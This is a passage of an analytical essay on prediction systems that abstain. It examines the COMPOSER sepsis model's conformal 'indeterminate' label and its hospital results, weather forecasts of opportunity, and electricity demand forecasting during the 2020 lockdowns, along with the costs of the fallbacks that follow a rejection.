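2. An encoder compresses the weighted record into 40 numbers.
3. COMPOSER compares these numbers with two reference sets of training records, one septic and one not. A record's strangeness is minus the sum of its cosine similarities to the records in the set, so a record that points in an unusual direction scores high.
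4. For each set, it computes the share of reference records that are at least as strange as the new one. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the record indeterminate and gives no risk score.

For example, if 3% of the septic records and 8% of the non-septic ones are at least as strange as the new record, the new record passes because of the non-septic records.

The shares are conformal p-values, which usually guarantee that a record exchangeable with either set will be rejected at most about 5% of the time. That guarantee doesn't hold here. In intensive care, COMPOSER rejected 25% to 28% of non-septic records and 12% to 14% of septic ones, depending on the group of patients. Even patients from the hospital that supplied the training data had rejection rates in these ranges.

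The likely reason is how Shashikumar and colleagues chose the reference sets. They set limits on missing data and on the size of the model's error, and picked the limits that gave the best detection score, instead of drawing records at random. The check therefore also rejects records that are common in the hospital but incomplete or hard to predict, so "indeterminate" covers both novelty and ambiguity.

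### How many false alarms did the check prevent?

The study used records of 515,720 patients from the intensive care units and emergency departments of two hospital systems. At the hospital that supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by an ordinary neural network. In the emergency department, it raised 78% fewer.

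Shashikumar and colleagues credit these reductions to the indeterminate label, but the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's encoder and its weighting of old measurements. COMPOSER rejected about a quarter of non-septic records in intensive care, and that quarter would have to contain about 85% of the false alarms for the label alone to explain the result. Comparing COMPOSER with and without its conformal check would show how much the label contributes.

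The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network in the same intensive care units. If false alarms fell by 85% and precision barely changed, correct alarms also fell by about 84%. But the comparison was meant to hold sensitivity, the share of septic records that raise an alarm, at 80%. The measures probably count alarms differently, since part of the evaluation silences the system for six hours after each alarm.

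COMPOSER rarely rejected all of a patient's septic records, because it makes a new prediction every hour. In a typical group, this happened to only 1.1% of septic patients. Even so, rejections seem to cluster. Septic patients in one intensive care group had an average of 8.5 septic records each, and if COMPOSER rejected 13% of records independently, it would almost never reject eight in a row. Some of the 1.1% may have had only one or two septic records, but others probably had records that looked unusual for hours.

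The model did well on the latest test data, which ran from August 2019 to February 2020. But the data end just before the pandemic, which would have been a much harder test.

### The hospital study

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 septic patients at two San Diego emergency departments. It compares the 705 days before COMPOSER's alerts went live in December 2022 with the 145 days after. The system sent nurses about 235 alerts a month, and for more than half of them the nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately.

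| Outcome | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital among septic patients | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

A statistical model estimated the middle column from earlier trends, the season and the patients' characteristics. By this estimate, COMPOSER reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths in five months.

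More than half of that reduction depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen from 10.3% to 11.4%. Observed mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 1 point. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the other hospital may have had illnesses that early treatment couldn't overcome. They add that staff may have changed their behaviour because they knew they were being watched. Both departments started using COMPOSER at the same time, so there was no comparison group.

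Even if COMPOSER saved lives, we can't attribute this to abstention, because the study compares COMPOSER with no alerts at all. The change also included staff training and six months of preparation. Abstention may have helped indirectly by keeping false alarms rare enough that nurses still paid attention to alerts, of which they left only 5.9% unacknowledged. A direct test would randomly assign patients to COMPOSER with or without the conformal check and report what happened to those with indeterminate records.

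No such trial appears to exist. The same group ran a randomised trial in these departments, but it tested whether prompt feedback to doctors improved their compliance with treatment rules (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*). Compliance rose by 13 points, and mortality did not change significantly.

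### Forecasts of opportunity

Daily weather forecasts lose their skill after about two weeks. To predict weekly averages further ahead, forecasters look for unusually predictable cases, called forecasts of opportunity. Barnes and Barnes designed their controlled abstention networks to find these cases. *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020) describes the two tasks of predicting accurately in such cases and recognising when they occur.

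Albers and Newman, in *A Priori Identification of Skillful Extratropical Subseasonal Forecasts*, use a linear inverse model, which learns from past winters how departures from normal weather tend to develop:

dx/dt = Lx + Bη

The vector x holds the current departures from normal in pressure, wind and tropical heating. The matrix L describes how they evolve on average, and Bη is random weather noise. The forecast for a time τ ahead is exp(Lτ)x, which fades towards zero, meaning normal weather for the season, as τ grows.

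The noise has the same variance whatever the starting state, so every forecast for the same lead time has the same expected squared error. The squared-error rule would therefore issue all of them or none. What varies is the signal, the size of the predicted departure from normal. If S is the ratio of signal to noise, the expected correlation between forecast and outcome is

ρ = S / √(1 + S²)

Suppose a departure halves every week and the noise after three weeks has a standard deviation of 2. A departure of 8 today leaves a signal of 1 after three weeks, so the signal-to-noise ratio S is 0.5 and the correlation ρ is 0.45. A departure of 16 gives S = 1 and ρ = 0.71. Albers and Newman call a forecast useful if the correlation is above 0.5 to 0.6, so only the forecast for the departure of 16 would qualify.

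The signal matters because users without a forecast would assume normal weather. If the signal is s and the noise variance is N, the expected squared error is N for the forecast and N + s² for the assumption of normal weather, so the forecast reduces it by s². A forecast of opportunity is one that greatly improves on that assumption, even if its own error is no smaller than usual. A strong signal also tends to come from an unusual starting state, so a novelty detector that measures distance from the average might reject some of the best opportunities.

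Albers and Newman found that 20% to 30% of forecasts were usable at weeks 3 and 4, and 10% at weeks 5 and 6. They could not distinguish the skill of the rest from chance. The same ρ identified the better forecasts of two more complex physical models, one European and one American. A simple statistical model can thus serve as the rejector for a more complex forecaster.

The evidence is weaker at the longest lead times. Over the twelve years covered by all three models, ρ did not identify the better forecasts for the Atlantic at weeks 5 and 6. Each model had only 440 forecasts at those lead times, so the most confident tenth contained 44, and many of these started within days of each other. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) notes that opportunities are rare in the historical record, which leaves few examples for training a model. *Assessing decadal variability of subseasonal forecasts of opportunity using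 explainable AI* found that, in climate simulations, predictability during forecasts of opportunity varied from decade to decade, so a threshold from one decade may not suit the next.

The US Climate Prediction Center has run a linear inverse model since late 2020 as guidance for its forecasters, according to Albers, Newman and colleagues (2023) in *A Linear Inverse Model for Improved Week 3-4 CPC Operational Outlooks*. Newman, in *A Linear Inverse Model for Improved Model Guidance of CPC's Week 3-4*, says that one of its purposes is to identify forecasts of opportunity in advance. The forecasters make the final decision, so an outlook isn't automatically withheld when its expected skill is low.

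Mayer and Barnes (2021), in *Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network*, used a network's confidence to pick out cases in the North Atlantic that were predictable 22 days ahead. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) looks for the climate conditions in which a corrected forecast beats the usual one, so that users know when to switch to it.

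Better forecasting can also reduce the need to abstain. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that learning to correct past errors doubled the modest subseasonal skill of the AI system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

### Electricity demand in spring 2020

When governments imposed lockdowns in 2020, electricity use changed within days. Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, describes household use rising and industrial use falling in many places, so both total electricity use and its split between households and industry changed.

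Day-ahead electricity forecasts got much worse during COVID-19 lockdowns. In the tests of *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), average percentage error was more than 5% higher in lockdown than in normal periods, and some errors almost tripled. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) blame models that rely on the calendar, the weather and historical data. They say the errors made production hard to schedule, at a high cost to producers and grid operators.

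Researchers responded by adapting the forecasts. Obst and colleagues let their model's coefficients change as each new observation arrived, and used data from Italy's lockdown to anticipate how French demand would change. The toolbox study retrained models on the new observations and corrected their forecasts with data on people's movements. This approach needed very few days of lockdown data. Both studies report lower errors. No study of this period appears to have tested abstention.

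A novelty detector would probably have reacted late. After the first day of the lockdown, only a seventh of a one-week input window would have been lockdown data, so the forecaster might have issued several bad forecasts before the detector responded. A government announcement would have given an earlier warning, but only to a person or a system that takes such announcements as input.

Once the detector did react, it might have rejected every forecast for weeks. A grid operator still has to schedule power stations for the next day, so the result would have depended on what replaced the rejected forecasts.

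### What follows a rejection

Let A be the average error of the issued forecasts, R the error that the withheld forecasts would have had, and F the error of the fallback on those same windows. Then

average error of the whole system = coverage × A + (1 − coverage) × F

reduction from abstaining = (1 − coverage) × (R − F)

Suppose a forecaster has a squared error of 4 on 90% of windows and 25 on the other 10%, and the system withholds its forecasts for exactly those 10%.

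| What follows a rejection | Error or cost on the withheld windows | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is withheld | 25 | 6.1 |
| Simpler forecast | 30 | 6.6 |
| Human forecast | 16 | 5.2 |
| No forecast, with extra reserve power | 9 | 4.5 |

Selective risk is 4 in each of the last three rows, but the simpler forecast makes the system worse than if it never abstained. F has to be measured on the windows where the system abstains, because a fallback that does well overall may do badly on them.

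**A simpler forecast** works well if past data cover the difficult condition. The timestamp router for San Diego traffic could use a historical average on weekends because its past data included many weekends. After a sudden change, simple methods can also fail. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) forecast demand a year ahead using a smoothed level of recent demand. When the forecast started during a lockdown, this level stayed too low for much of the following year, although demand was low only temporarily.

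**A wider interval** keeps some information and shows the user how much reserve to hold. Its width is hard to choose because novel windows have no past errors to calibrate it, and the intervals that Lawal and colleagues tested under shift were often far too narrow. An operator could use the full range of demand for that hour in past years, but a lockdown might push demand outside even that range.

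**Handing the decision to a person** makes sense if that person has information the model lacks. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* takes this approach for patients who already have sepsis. When its model can't tell whether a patient is likely to survive or die, it flags the patient for a clinician, who can examine them in person.

A second model with new information can fill the same role. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) add one to COMPOSER to handle uncertain risk scores (0.5 to 0.75). A language model searches the clinical notes for signs and symptoms, and a calculator uses them to rank possible diagnoses. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

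In a live test on 754 emergency visits, COMPOSER alone had a sensitivity of 70.8% and a precision of 25.1%. Adding the ranked diagnoses raised precision to 58.2% without changing sensitivity. A simpler fallback, which used the notes only to estimate the likelihood of sepsis, raised precision to 36.3%. Both fallbacks handled the same range of scores, so much of the gain came from the choice of fallback.

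On earlier data, a language model that judged sepsis in every patient from the notes alone had a sensitivity of only 34.4%. Notes were therefore a poor replacement for COMPOSER but useful when its score was uncertain. The test was not randomised and did not measure whether patients did better. It covered uncertain scores but left open what to do with indeterminate records.

By default, an abstention often leads to no action. Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate record differently from a low risk score. If neither triggers an alert, a nurse can't tell them apart, and the abstention has the same effect as a forecast of no sepsis. They suggest separating indeterminate records by risk score and amount of missing data, so that a record with too few measurements could prompt staff to order laboratory tests.

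### Rejections come in clusters

A system that withholds 10% of its daily forecasts leaves about 36 days a year without one. Staff have to cover about three days a month if these are scattered, but about five weeks in a row if they all fall in a single unusual period.

Rejected forecasts that come in clusters can also overwhelm the people who review them. A weather office that makes 200 forecasts a day and normally rejects 10% needs enough staff to review 20. If an unusual week raises the rejection rate to 60%, those staff receive 120 cases a day and leave 100 unreviewed. Sharing staff between regions would not solve the problem when an event such as a lockdown affects many regions at once.

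Losing a forecast may also be more costly in these periods. The rules in earlier sections use a fixed penalty c for abstaining, but c can depend on the situation:

issue if expected squared error ≤ c(x)

On an ordinary day, reserve power might cost a grid operator the equivalent of a squared error of 9, so the operator should buy reserve rather than use a forecast with an expected squared error of 25. If every neighbouring grid also needs reserve, the price may rise to the equivalent of 36, and the same forecast becomes worth using. A system with its abstention cost c fixed at 9 would still withhold the forecast, leaving the operator to buy the more expensive reserve.

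### After a lasting change

If people permanently switch to working from home, a detector trained on earlier years will go on rejecting their electricity data, even if the forecaster predicts their use well. COMPOSER would have the same problem if a hospital changed its laboratory equipment and the new readings differed from those in its training data.

Shashikumar and colleagues propose using the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate records as a signal to retrain. In the hospital study, Boussina and colleagues monitored the inputs on a dashboard and checked sensitivity and precision every two weeks. They planned to retrain the model if performance fell below set limits, but had not needed to by the time of publication.

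If the designer adds the new windows to the detector's reference set but leaves the forecaster unchanged, the detector stops rejecting those windows and the system issues bad forecasts. The designer needs to update the forecaster first, and let the detector accept the new windows only after the forecaster has proved accurate on later ones. This takes time, because ten weeks of data contain only about ten non-overlapping one-week windows.

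Retraining too early is also risky. The year-ahead electricity forecasts were wrong because they projected a temporary fall in demand forward. While a change is under way, the data may not show whether it will last, so deciding whether to retrain may require outside knowledge, such as when a lockdown is due to end.

### Can users plan for a known gap?

Defenders of abstention can reply that a forecaster without a reject option fails in the same unusual periods, but without warning. Suppose demand on a grid is 50 gigawatts and forecasts are typically off by 2%, or 1 gigawatt. If the error triples, an operator who holds the usual 1 gigawatt of reserve may run short, while one who knows about the problem can hold 3.

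This reply is convincing if the warning comes early enough to act on and the user has prepared a response. Weather forecasts of opportunity meet both conditions. A farmer who gets no forecast for week 4 can plan for normal weather, as farmers did before these forecasts existed. A day-ahead demand forecaster that first detects a lockdown on its third day meets neither condition for the first two days.

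The system can also give the warning without withholding the forecast. The grid operator could receive the poor forecast with a clear label and still buy the extra reserve. The operator then keeps whatever information the forecast contains, which is valuable if the only fallback is worse. Withholding is safer if users tend to ignore labels, or if software acts on the forecast before anyone reads the warning.
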